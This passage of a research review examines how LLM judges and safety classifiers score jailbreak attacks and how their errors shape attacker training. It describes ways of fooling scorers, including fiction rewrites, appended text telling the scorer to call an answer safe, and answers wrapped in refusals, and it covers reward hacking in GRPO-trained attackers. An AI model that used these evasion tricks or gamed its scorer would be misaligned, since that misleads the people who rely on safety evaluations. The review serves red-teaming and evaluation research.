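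Researchers who test newer judges have to allow for answers that vary when the same input is repeated. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked two trained classifiers as well as GPT and GLM models prompted to act as judges. They compared each attack's effect with how often the judge changed its answer on a repeated, unaltered input.

A trained classifier's scores are more repeatable than a judge's because it produces them without sampling text. Training has little to do with this, since a general model scored by the probability of its first word also does no sampling, and a trained classifier that wrote out its reasoning would vary as a judge does.

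Studies of general answer quality differ widely on how repeatable judges are. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of cases from MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions. Its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, was 0.56. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B, also on MT-Bench. Differences in model size, grading format or sampling settings could explain the gap, so developers need to measure repeatability on the exact set-up they use.

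Random flips in an LLM judge's verdicts are more likely to affect the result when an attack makes many attempts. If a target gives the same borderline refusal 50 times, a trained classifier gives it the same score each time, but a judge with a 1% chance of flagging it on each call has about a 40% chance of flagging it at least once.

### Averaging calls and reading probabilities

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant recommend running the judge several times and averaging the results. Averaging favors the judge's most frequent verdict on an answer, whether or not that verdict is correct. If a judge calls a harmless answer harmful on 30% of calls, the majority verdict of five independent calls will be wrong 16% of the time, and that of nine calls 10%. If the answer is harmful, the same 30% rate means that a majority of five catches it only 16% of the time, compared with 30% for a single call.

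Combining several verdicts from a judge sometimes barely improves accuracy. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. On the safety pairs, combining verdicts tripled the computation and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points. Adding a written rubric helped the two larger models much more and increased computation by only about 25%. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84% to 95% and the 1.7-billion one's from 72% to 84%, but the smallest model got worse.

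Another option is to read the judge's probabilities for every possible grade, which takes a single call. Suppose a judge grades two answers from 1 to 5. It gives the first answer a 50% chance of a 3, 30% of a 4 and 20% of a 5. It gives the second a 50% chance of a 3, 30% of a 2 and 20% of a 1. The most likely grade is 3 in both cases, but the averages are 3.7 and 2.3.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average of a judge's grade distribution beat its most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench's safety pairs, the improvement was modest. When the judges graded each answer separately and wrote no reasoning, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 89.7% for GPT-4o and from 78.2% to 80.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The average is more useful for breaking ties. Across all of RewardBench, the most likely grade was the same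 for both answers in 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama's. On those pairs, the average was right about 70% of the time. This would help an attacker choose which of two tied attempts to build on.

Having the judge write out its reasoning before it grades removes much of this information. The average standard deviation of GPT-4o's grades, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.10 without reasoning and 0.04 with it. By the time the judge gives a grade, it has already written one line of argument, and its probabilities no longer reflect the grades that other arguments would have led to. With reasoning, averaging lowered Llama's accuracy on the safety pairs from 76.2% to 73.0%.

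Some services do not return probabilities. Li and colleagues used one of these services to run their judges, so they had to ask each judge to write down a probability, which they consider weaker evidence of the model's confidence.

### Changing the answer but not the harm

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether style alone changes a verdict. They took 100 labelled answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person relabelled the rewritten answers and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. All four scorers in this test are trained classifiers, though the paper calls them "LLM judges". The story style affected their verdicts most.

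| Trained classifier | Harmful answers missed: original | Harmful answers missed: as a story | Harmless answers flagged: original | Harmless answers flagged: as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more of the 50 harmful answers when they were written as fiction, which raised its false negative rate by 24 percentage points. On this set, where half the answers are harmful, the attack success rate (ASR) it reports would fall from 55% to 39% with no change in the harm. An attack that gets its target to answer as fiction could therefore look weaker than it is. The news style doubled the classifier's false negative rate to 24%, while bullet points made little difference to any of the four scorers.

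The one general-purpose grader in the paper, Selene Mini, is an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to grade text of any kind. Eiras and colleagues prompted it with a safety rubric. They left it out of the style test and tested it only on additions meant to deceive a scorer. When the answer ended with text instructing the scorer to call it safe, Selene Mini's accuracy fell from 89% to 10%, while the accuracy of the four classifiers moved by no more than 4 points. The classifiers had other weaknesses. WildGuard, the most accurate of them on the original answers, missed every harmful answer when a long refusal came before and after it.

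Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested smaller changes on prompted judges. They showed each judge two copies of an answer, one with an apology added at the start, and asked which was safer. The correct verdict is a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points and GPT-4o by 83, while Command R favoured the plain copy by 49. Command R Plus was almost unaffected. The effect was smaller when the two answers came from different models. In that test, adding apologies to one model's answers shifted its win rate by up to 15 points, and swapping the order of the answers shifted it by up to 29. Judges that agreed more with human labels were not necessarily steadier. A panel of three judges, chosen partly because their biases ran in opposite directions, was much steadier than single judges but still sensitive to apologies and order.

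A judge can give the same verdict on repeated runs and still be swayed by the order in which it sees the two answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B almost never changed its verdict on a repeat, but swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19% of pairs in MT-Bench and 37% in JudgeBench, another general benchmark. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 4% and 2%. Reasoning seems to reduce the effect. On RewardBench's safety pairs, Jayarao and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in both orders 89% of the time without reasoning and 93% with it. Point-wise scoring avoids order effects because the judge sees only one answer at a time.

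Translation is a harsher test. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six prompted judges decide whether answers were safe, in English and in machine translations into five other languages. Each judge's alpha across the languages was between 0.37 and 0.80 for requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. For advice in regulated fields such as finance and for automated decisions, it was between 0.09 and 0.58, leaving out one judge that gave every answer the same verdict. Command A, the judge with an alpha of 0.09, had matching verdicts 98.7% of the time. It gave nearly all the answers the same verdict, so most matches would have happened by chance, and the few exceptions varied with the language. If a well-defended target refuses nearly every request, raw agreement could likewise hide unstable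 verdicts on the few answers that aren't refusals. Some of the variation may come from mistranslation or from sampling, because the judges ran at their default temperatures.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on changes in formatting, wording and length, and found none reliable on all four benchmarks.

These tests applied different changes to different scorers, so they cannot show which kind is steadier. In Gao's direct comparison, the classifier did better, but only against small judges.

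### Rewording the rubric

A prompted judge also depends on the wording of its instructions. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, kept records of software agents' actions fixed and rewrote the safety policy that the judge applied to them. Some rewrites kept the meaning, for example by replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" or by moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators confirmed that these versions were equivalent. To separate the effect of wording from ordinary repeat variation, the researchers computed

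excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after the rewrite − share that change when the identical prompt runs again

The rate of excess flips reached 9.1 percentage points across four small commercial models. Moving the exceptions caused the most excess flips in three of them. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol had no excess flips.

Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts. It changed 32% to 71% of them, nearly always from unsafe to safe. That is at least three times as many as changed under equivalent wording, so the figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that judges react about as strongly to meaningless rewrites as to real changes of standard. It is more worrying that 18% to 43% of the flips under equivalent wording were on cases where human labels were the same under a strict and a lenient standard, so borderline behaviour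 cannot explain those flips.

A prompted judge's sensitivity to its rubric is also useful, because it lets a developer change the definition of harm without new training data. A scorer that ignored its instructions would give perfectly steady scores when the rubric was reworded, but it would also miss a real change in the definition. ASRs are comparable only if the rubric stays the same word for word, even when an edit looks harmless.

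### Replacing the scorer

Replacing one trained classifier with another can change an ASR more than rewording a rubric does. In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) ran 10 attacks against 25 models on 300 HarmBench requests and scored all 5,269,564 answers with both the HarmBench classifier and the fine-tuned StrongREJECT classifier. StrongREJECT defines success more strictly and gave lower ASRs throughout. Because the gap varied, reaching 25% for particular attacks and 24% across models, the choice of classifier could change which attack looks strongest or which model looks safest. There were no human labels, so the comparison cannot show which classifier was more accurate.

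Beyer and colleagues also re-examined a published comparison in which people had checked the automated results. On 313 StrongREJECT requests, automated scoring rated OpenAI's o1 safe on about 87.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 78.9%, by their reading of a chart. If the two models were equally safe, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. Human checking put o1 at 92% and Claude at 90%, a gap that chance could easily produce. The automated scorer had understated Claude's safety by about 11 points and o1's by about 4.5.

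The gaps can be wider between different types of scorer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes repeating unaltered harmful requests many times, with an ASR of 100% when scored by a search for refusal phrases, 50% by a Qwen3 judge, and 42% by an informal manual review. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared multi-turn attacks and rescored them, counting an attack as successful only if three judges agreed. ASRs fell most for attacks whose developers had used permissive yes/no judges, and less for those measured with a graded judge.

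Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, studied Garak, an open-source scanner that runs ready-made attacks on a model and reports an ASR for each category. Most of Garak's built-in scorers match text patterns. The researchers collected about 23,000 answers from three target models and scored them again with Grok 4.1 as a prompted judge. Grok's verdicts differed from Garak's on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of answers in six of those categories. The study compares mostly rule-based scorers with a judge, so it has little bearing on trained classifiers.

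The paper reports that ASRs could vary by up to 33% in either direction, and estimates this range in three steps:

1. A second judge, GPT-5.2, labels the same answers without seeing the earlier verdicts.
2. The researchers calculate how often Grok agrees with it in each attack category.
3. They subtract that agreement from 100% and use the remainder as the margin on either side of Grok's ASR.

If Grok's verdicts gave an ASR of 40% and matched GPT-5.2's on 67% of answers, the range would run from 7% to 73%. GPT-5.2's ASR would lie at one end only if every disagreement went the same way. If the disagreements split evenly, it would also be 40%. The 33% is therefore an upper limit on the difference between two judges' ASRs, and the observed difference could be much smaller. Even that limit may be too low, because the paper's table shows only 59.5% agreement for one category, which implies a margin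 of about 40 points.

GPT-5.2 agreed with a human annotator, the paper's first author, on 93% of 200 answers. Grok matched GPT-5.2's labels 89% of the time and Garak's own scorers matched them 72% of the time, although Garak's scorers did better in four of the 22 categories. A majority vote of Grok and two other judges matched the labels 88% of the time, no better than Grok alone.

### Steady but wrong

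Repeatability and correctness need separate tests. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) runs two small judges three times on each answer to measure repeatability, and compares their scores with those of nine human raters to assess correctness.

The HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful stories in a test by Eiras and colleagues. Run again at the same settings, it should miss the same 18, so a developer who checked only whether its scores repeat would not notice the errors. Choosing requests that are easier to score does not fully prevent such errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* kept only the 41 requests that its four classifiers scored most accurately, and average accuracy was still 70%.

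If a judge raises a false alarm at random, scoring the answer a few more times will often expose it. But a deterministic classifier will raise the same false alarm every time, so the developer needs a person, or a scorer without the same weakness, to catch it.

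## How scoring errors change what an attacker learns

How much a scorer's errors harm an attacker's training depends on how the training method turns scores into updates and whether the errors follow a pattern the attacker can learn.

### Comparing attacks within a group

Many recent attackers learn by group-relative training, usually with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The attacker writes several attacks on the same goal, and the algorithm compares their rewards to give each attack an advantage:

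advantage = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

An update makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Attacks are compared only with others that pursue the same goal, so an easy goal does not raise an attack's advantage.

Suppose a group has 16 attacks and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If eight attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is +3.87 and each failure's is −0.26. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) derives that, with binary rewards, a success has an advantage of about √((1 − p)/p), where p is the success rate. Training therefore strongly reinforces a lone success, even when the scorer has mistaken a failed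 attack for a successful one.

If all the attacks in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. For G attacks that each succeed with probability p, the chance of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that all G attacks in a group receive the same binary reward is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With p = 0.02 and G = 16, this is about 72%, and in nearly all of those groups every attack fails. With p = 0.001, it is 98%. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to explain why training with a binary reward fails against the strongest targets. The paper's attacker had an attack success rate of 0% after training directly against either of two GPT-5.6 models, because it had no successful attacks to learn from. After training on a sequence of weaker targets, each of which it could already beat occasionally,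 it succeeded within ten attempts on 94% of test cases against one model and 45% against the other.

### What graded scores add and what they cost

A graded score can distinguish between attacks that all fail. If one answer is a flat refusal and another engages with part of the request, a judge can give the second a higher grade, so the attacker can learn from that group of attempts. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) uses graded compliance scores for this reason, but keeps a strict threshold for what counts as a successful attack.

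The way a system combines grades can remove this benefit. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), GPT-4.1 grades each answer from 0 to 10 on how well it matches the attacker's goal, how harmful it is and how detailed it is, and the reward multiplies the grades. Multiplication keeps the reward low for a detailed answer to some other request. But if every refusal gets a zero for harm, all the refusals in a group again receive the same reward, zero.

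Graded scores also carry a risk, because the algorithm divides by the group's spread however small it is. Suppose that 16 attacks all draw plain refusals, and a judge scores 15 of them 0 and one 0.01 for no good reason. That one attack gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as if it were the group's only real success. A classifier's probability is also a graded score, so a meaningless difference between 0.001 and 0.002 can have the same effect.

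Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage". They trained image generators on scores that were nearly the same for all the images in a group. One scoring model gave dark images slightly higher scores, and the generator's images became unnaturally dark while its score kept rising. They address this by comparing the images in pairs and using each image's win rate as its reward, which spreads the rewards out. This would not obviously help an attacker whose attempts all fail, because a pairwise scorer ranks even plain refusals, and the win rates would turn an arbitrary ranking into clear differences in reward.

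Binary rewards limit this amplification. In a group of eight, the standard deviation of a mixed set of zeros and ones is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it makes the scale differ between groups by a factor of at most 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves this and shows that when the reward is an average of 40 people's votes, the algorithm can amplify a single vote 40-fold in the worst case. One training run with such averages diverged after about 850 steps, but a run on another model, with a control on output length, was stable. Developers can also leave out the division by the group's standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does.

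### Random errors

Suppose that a scorer's mistakes depend only on whether the attack truly succeeded. The expected reward then follows the same formula as a reported attack success rate (ASR). For an attack with a true success probability p, a scorer with recall t and false positive rate f gives an average reward of

f + (t − f) × p

The first term, f, is the same for every attack, so subtracting the group mean removes it, leaving the true difference between attacks multiplied by t − f. In Gao's audit, the HarmBench classifier had a recall (t) of 0.974 and a false positive rate (f) of 0.16. At those rates, if one attack succeeds 10 percentage points more often than another, the measured gap is 8.1 points.

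Dividing by the group's standard deviation restores the size of the updates but doesn't remove the noise, so less of each update reflects real success. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average gap in advantage between true successes and true failures is (t − f)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With a true success rate of 2% and a large group, the gap is 7.1 for a perfect scorer and 2.1 for the classifier.

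On the same figures, the noise comes mainly from failed attacks scored as successes. In 10,000 attacks with a true success rate of 2%, the classifier would reward about 195 of the 200 real successes and 1,568 of the 9,800 failures, so about 89% of the rewarded attacks would be false successes. These false successes also hide the lack of signal. Only 4.5% of groups of 16 attacks would have uniform rewards, compared with 72% under a perfect scorer, but 71% of the groups with mixed rewards would contain no successful attack.

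The 89% figure depends heavily on which audit the error rates come from. The table shows the same calculation with rates from three audits. The last column gives the number of attempts needed to detect a small difference between two kinds of attack, as a multiple of the number needed with a perfect scorer. All the figures are derived on the assumption that errors are random.

| Scorer and audit | Recall | False positive rate | False share of rewarded attacks at p = 2% | Attempts needed |
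|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, Gao | 97% | 16% | 89% | 11 × |
| HarmBench classifier, Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh | 87% | 3% | 63% | 3.3 × |
| HarmBench classifier, Wan and colleagues | 56% | 0.6% | 35% | 2.8 × |
| GPT-5.2 judge, Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh | 89% | 5% | 72% | 4.2 × |
| GPT-4o judge, Wan and colleagues | 81% | 0.8% | 33% | 1.9 × |
| Qwen2.5 7B judge, Gao | 17% | 0.9% | 72% | 23 × |

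The HarmBench classifier does better in the audit where its recall is 56% than in the one where its recall is 97%, because its false positive rate is much lower in the first. When 98% of attacks fail, false positives matter most. Low recall still makes a scorer worse, as it does for the small Qwen judge. Some of these false positive rates are based on only two or three false positives, so the ranking of the scorers is uncertain.

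A classifier can have high recall and still raise many false alarms. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) audited a safety classifier that caught at least 91% of the harmful answers that each of twelve models gave to jailbreak prompts. Its precision was only about 0.6, and many of the answers it flagged were refusals.

Random errors slow learning without reversing it, as long as t is greater than f. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small model to write Python programs while randomly changing the verdicts of the program that checked them. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of problems on its first try.

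| False positive rate | False negative rate | t − f | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Their theory predicts that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training if t exceeds f. The runs lasted only 1,410 steps, too few to confirm this. The prediction fails when training penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, as it does in many systems. The penalty then balances the weakened reward before the model has learned everything it could, so noise lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

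The two middle rows have the same t − f, yet the false positives did more harm. The gap is much larger at a success rate of 2%. By the calculation behind the first table, a scorer that misses 70% of successes and flags no failures needs 3.4 times as many attempts as a perfect one, while a scorer that catches every success and flags 70% of failures needs 118 times as many. At a success rate of 50%, the two would need the same number of attempts, and above that the scorer that misses successes would need more. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also found that false positives did more harm, at lower noise levels. Its GRPO-trained model scored 48.4 with a clean checker, 47.8 with 10% false negatives and 46.8 with 10% false positives, averaged over three runs.

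Tolerance for noise also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of imperfect rewards. In one, a Qwen model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of questions reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without noise. A Llama model collapsed at 30% noise, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

### Errors that the attacker can learn to trigger

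The calculation changes if the errors depend on something in the answer. Suppose that 20% of attacks draw a refusal that repeats the dangerous request, and that the scorer wrongly flags 80% of those refusals as successes but no other failed attacks. Its overall false positive rate is again about 16%. But attacks that draw such a refusal now score 0.80 on average, while the rest, which include all the real successes, average about 0.02. Training would therefore favour attacks that draw these refusals. If every attack came to draw one, the measured ASR would be 80% and the true rate would be zero.

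If the scorer's errors are random, the 89% of rewards that are false are spread evenly across all kinds of failed attack, and their effects cancel out over many updates. Systematic errors repeatedly reward the same kinds of failed attack, so an attacker seeking higher rewards learns to produce them, which is how reward hacking arises. The false positive rate also rises during training, so a measurement made before training understates it.

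Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such flaws in a checker for arithmetic answers. One version accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did most of the arithmetic properly. Accuracy levelled off at 64%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text with made-up results, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% after clean training.

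Two properties of the trigger explain most of the difference. The first is how often the model already produces it, since training cannot reinforce what the model never writes. The second is what Egashira and colleagues call the conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger. It is positive if those answers are better than the rest of their group. Common triggers tend to stall progress if their conditional advantage is positive and to make performance collapse if it is negative. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually fade away.

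A refusal that repeats the request has a negative conditional advantage for an attacker because it never contains the harmful content. An agreeing opening probably has a positive one because real successes often start that way. A scorer that overrates agreeing openings would therefore leave the attacker with some real successes but little added reward for finding more.

Systematic false negatives did less damage in these experiments. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy recovered. An attacker might likewise keep learning but stop producing the kinds of successful attacks that its scorer misses.

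The overall error rate was a poor guide to the outcome. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct one, whether too high or too low. Making it accept them on only one side reduced false positives at the start but made the final result worse, because all the remaining errors pushed the model in the same direction. Using a perfect checker on one step in ten largely fixed the stalled runs, but preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two.

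Repeated errors do not always grow, however. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi examine ordinary software tests that accept some wrong programs every time. They report that these leaky tests raised the training reward without changing accuracy on separate tests, and that the false positives did not spread over 800 steps. Training can exploit an error only if the model can produce outputs that trigger it.

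### Over-optimisation

The idea that a score becomes less reliable when something is optimised against it is older than this work. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so they used labels from a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised a language model against each one. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

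Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model has moved from its starting point. The true score followed

d × (α − β × d) when a program picked the best of many answers, and

d × (α − β × log d) under reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they turn into losses. In the first formula the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), after which further optimisation makes the answers worse. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they allowed more optimisation before the answers got worse. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping earlier.

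Gao and colleagues also explain why noise alone should not produce the fall. If the score is the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then an increase in the score predicts an increase in true value of

Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise))

times that amount. With equal variances, half of each gain is real. The fraction is never negative, so a higher score still means a better answer on average. For the true value to fall, the relationship between score and value has to change, and the researchers attribute this mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as exactly this regime, in which raising the score lowers the true reward.

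An attacker is well placed to reach it because its task is to draw out answers that the target does not normally give, and a classifier's training data may contain few of them. The 2022 formulas do not show when this would happen, because their constants come from one large model's judgments of general chat answers.

### Losing variety

Training can also narrow an attacker to a few patterns. Tava (2026) tracked this narrowing through a complete training loop in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. In each of 24 rounds, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 goals, and the HarmBench classifier's binary verdict was the only reward. The defender also trained in one run and stayed fixed in another. In a third run, the defender trained while the attacker learned at half the normal rate.

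Tava measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same goal. By the end, it had fallen to 55% of the untrained attacker's level with a defender that was also training, 52% with a fixed defender and 71% at the slower rate. In the run where the defender was also training, at least 83% of attacks in the last four rounds opened with the same four words. The success rate against the untrained defender on a separate set of goals rose to 84%. An earlier paper, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), found similar falls in three runs, to between 61% and 63%.

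The likely cause is the success-only reward, which did not favour trying anything different. Successful attacks were less varied than the full set of attacks from the first round onward, and an attack that resembled an earlier success was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks. In the three earlier runs, groups with a single success supplied 45% to 66% of all positive advantage over the first three updates, so a false alarm in such a group would have had a large effect on those updates.

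A perfect scorer would not prevent this narrowing. In Rad and colleagues' model, training with an accurate reward still concentrates on whichever correct approach was most common at the start, so a loss of variety does not prove that the scorer is faulty. But a faulty scorer makes the narrowing more harmful, because the surviving pattern may fool the scorer without working on the target.

Tava's data cannot show whether that happened. The HarmBench classifier supplied both the reward and the success rate, and no person checked its verdicts, so the favoured attacks may have exploited either a weakness in the defender or a bias in the classifier. Each setting had a single run, and no run used an LLM judge. Longer attacks account for part of the measured fall in variety.

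Adding a reward for variety is an obvious but unreliable remedy. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the reward made successful attacks more varied and raised the attack success rate on unfamiliar goals when a Qwen model was both target and judge. With a Gemma model in both roles and different training settings, the reward made training collapse.

### What this implies for judges and classifiers

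Whether a scorer's errors repeat does not determine how much they matter in training. If a trained classifier's errors on different texts share no pattern, they act like random noise, even though each one repeats exactly. An LLM judge's errors average out if they vary between calls. But when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated a run, few of the GPT-4 judges' verdicts changed, so most of a judge's errors may be as persistent as a classifier's.

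The theory predicts that a judge with detailed grades should help most at the start, when nearly every attack fails, provided its grades for failed attacks are meaningful. A binary classifier with few false alarms should be safer once successes are common enough to fill the groups. A judge that misses most successes, like the small Qwen models in Gao's audit, should slow an attacker down more than mislead it. A classifier that counts many refusals as successes should let an attacker raise its reward quickly, but with a greater risk that the attacks themselves haven't improved.

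Evidence from mathematics training suggests that the form of a scorer's output may matter more than whether the scorer was trained. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a model learned to fool a fine-tuned checker that generated text, but not one that only returned a score. The HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard are language models that give very short verdicts, so they fall between these two designs. Gupta and Joshi also report that fine-tuning a judge on phrases that had fooled it cut its false positives during training from an average of 655 to 42, although a new search found other phrases that fooled it up to 31% of the time.

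Most of these results come from models that write the text being scored. An attacker usually controls that text only indirectly, because the target writes the answer, and this could put some of a scorer's weaknesses out of reach. But many scorers also read the attacker's prompt, so the attacker writes part of the scorer's input directly. None of the formulas covers the difference between direct and indirect control, and Gupta and Joshi note that no theory yet predicts how group-relative training responds to errors that a model can exploit. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

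Error rates from a fixed set of answers do not show which kind of scorer is better for training an attacker. A developer would have to label answers from the beginning and end of a training run and check whether the false positive rate rose.

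## Experiments that train or guide attackers with different scorers

A clean comparison of a judge and a classifier would run the same attacker twice, change only the scorer, and have people or a held-out scorer count the successes. Five studies come close enough to be useful, but each has at least one of three flaws: something else changed along with the scorer, the scorers were all of one kind, or a scorer that had guided the attacks also measured the final results. Two of the studies use the scores to choose which attacks to keep during a search, without changing any model's weights. The other three train the attacker on the scores.

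### A pairwise judge against a classifier's probability

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, built a search that keeps its best attacks in a grid of 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack. It repeats four steps:

1. A program picks an attack from the grid and a cell to fill, and a language model rewrites the attack to fit that cell.
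2. The target answers the new attack.
3. The scorer compares this answer with the answer to the attack that already occupies the cell.
4. If the new answer is more harmful, the new attack takes the cell.

In the standard version, the scorer was a prompted Llama 2 70B, which read the two answers without the prompts and picked the more harmful one. It did this several times with the order swapped, and the majority decided. The comparison version instead used Llama Guard's probability that an answer was unsafe, and a new attack replaced the one in its grid cell whenever its answer scored higher. Both versions attacked Llama 2 7B Chat. Llama Guard and a prompted GPT-4 then each measured the share of attacks in the grid that succeeded.

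The search guided by Llama Guard had the higher attack success rate (ASR) when attacks were scored with Llama Guard, but the lower one when they were scored with GPT-4. Samvelyan and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking. They also read the prompts from that search and found them lower in quality.

The scorers differed in format as well as kind, so this result does not show that judges guide a search better than classifiers. Llama Guard scores attacks with a probability, which cannot exceed 1. Once the attack in a cell scored 0.99, a new one could hardly beat it, however harmful the answer, and replacements became rare. The judge made pairwise choices, which have no ceiling, so it kept replacing attacks. Some of the later replacements may have been arbitrary choices between equally harmful answers. A judge that graded from 1 to 5 would have hit a ceiling too. Researchers have tested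 the pairwise format separately from the kind of scorer when training defenders, but not in this search.

GPT-4 was not a neutral evaluator either, because it is a prompted general model like the judge, and the two may share mistakes that Llama Guard does not make. Both versions also used Llama Guard's probability to decide which cells the search worked on most, so the judge's version still depended partly on Llama Guard.

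GPT-4 matched human labels only slightly better than Llama Guard did. Four of the researchers labelled 100 answers and counted 70% of the attacks as successful, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. GPT-4 agreed with a human label 81% of the time and Llama Guard 78%, while people agreed with one another 83% of the time. The sample appears to come from grids that the judge had filled. A search guided by Llama Guard would collect more of the answers that Llama Guard wrongly flags, so it would probably agree with people less often on answers from that search.

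Another result in the paper suggests that Llama Guard raises more false alarms when the target is better defended. Without a system prompt, the ASR against Llama 2 7B Chat was 92% when scored by GPT-4 and 95% when scored by Llama Guard. With a system prompt that stressed safety, it was 51% and 74%, so the gap grew from 3 points to 23. Llama Guard may have counted some of the additional refusals as successes, but GPT-4 could also have missed more of the real successes. The paper has no separate human labels for the two settings to show which explanation is right.

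Each step took two batches of calls to the model that rewrites attacks, one to the target and four to the judge, so judging took 8,000 of the 14,000 batches in a run of 2,000 steps. Llama Guard needs one call per new answer, because the program can store the old answer's score.

### Four scoring functions in one search

Pala, Toh and colleagues (2025), in *Ferret*, kept the grid and tried four ways of scoring. At each step, a prompted Mistral 7B writes five candidate attacks instead of one. Llama Guard 2 discards candidates that do not match the intended kind of harm, and a scoring function picks the best of the rest to challenge the attack in the cell. The four scoring functions were:

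- **Llama Guard 2**: the classifier's probability that the candidate is unsafe.
- **Judge**: a prompted Mistral 7B that compares candidates in pairs, with the order swapped.
- **Judge, then Llama Guard 2**: the judge removes candidates that are less harmful than the attack in the cell, and the classifier picks among the others.
- **Reward model**: a Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on 24,000 pairs, with the more harmful member of each pair marked. The labels came from rankings by the Mistral judge and Llama Guard.

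The final measurement used Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4 as scorers. The grid combined 11 kinds of harm with 10 attack styles, so each figure in the table is a share of 110 attacks.

| Scoring function | Llama 2 7B Chat: ASR by Llama Guard 2 | Llama 2 7B Chat: ASR by GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B Instruct: ASR by Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct: ASR by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 100% | 78% | 100% | 76% |
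| Judge | 97% | 75% | 99% | 89% |
| Judge, then Llama Guard 2 | 94% | 91% | 95% | 80% |
| Reward model | 95% | 95% | 94% | 89% |

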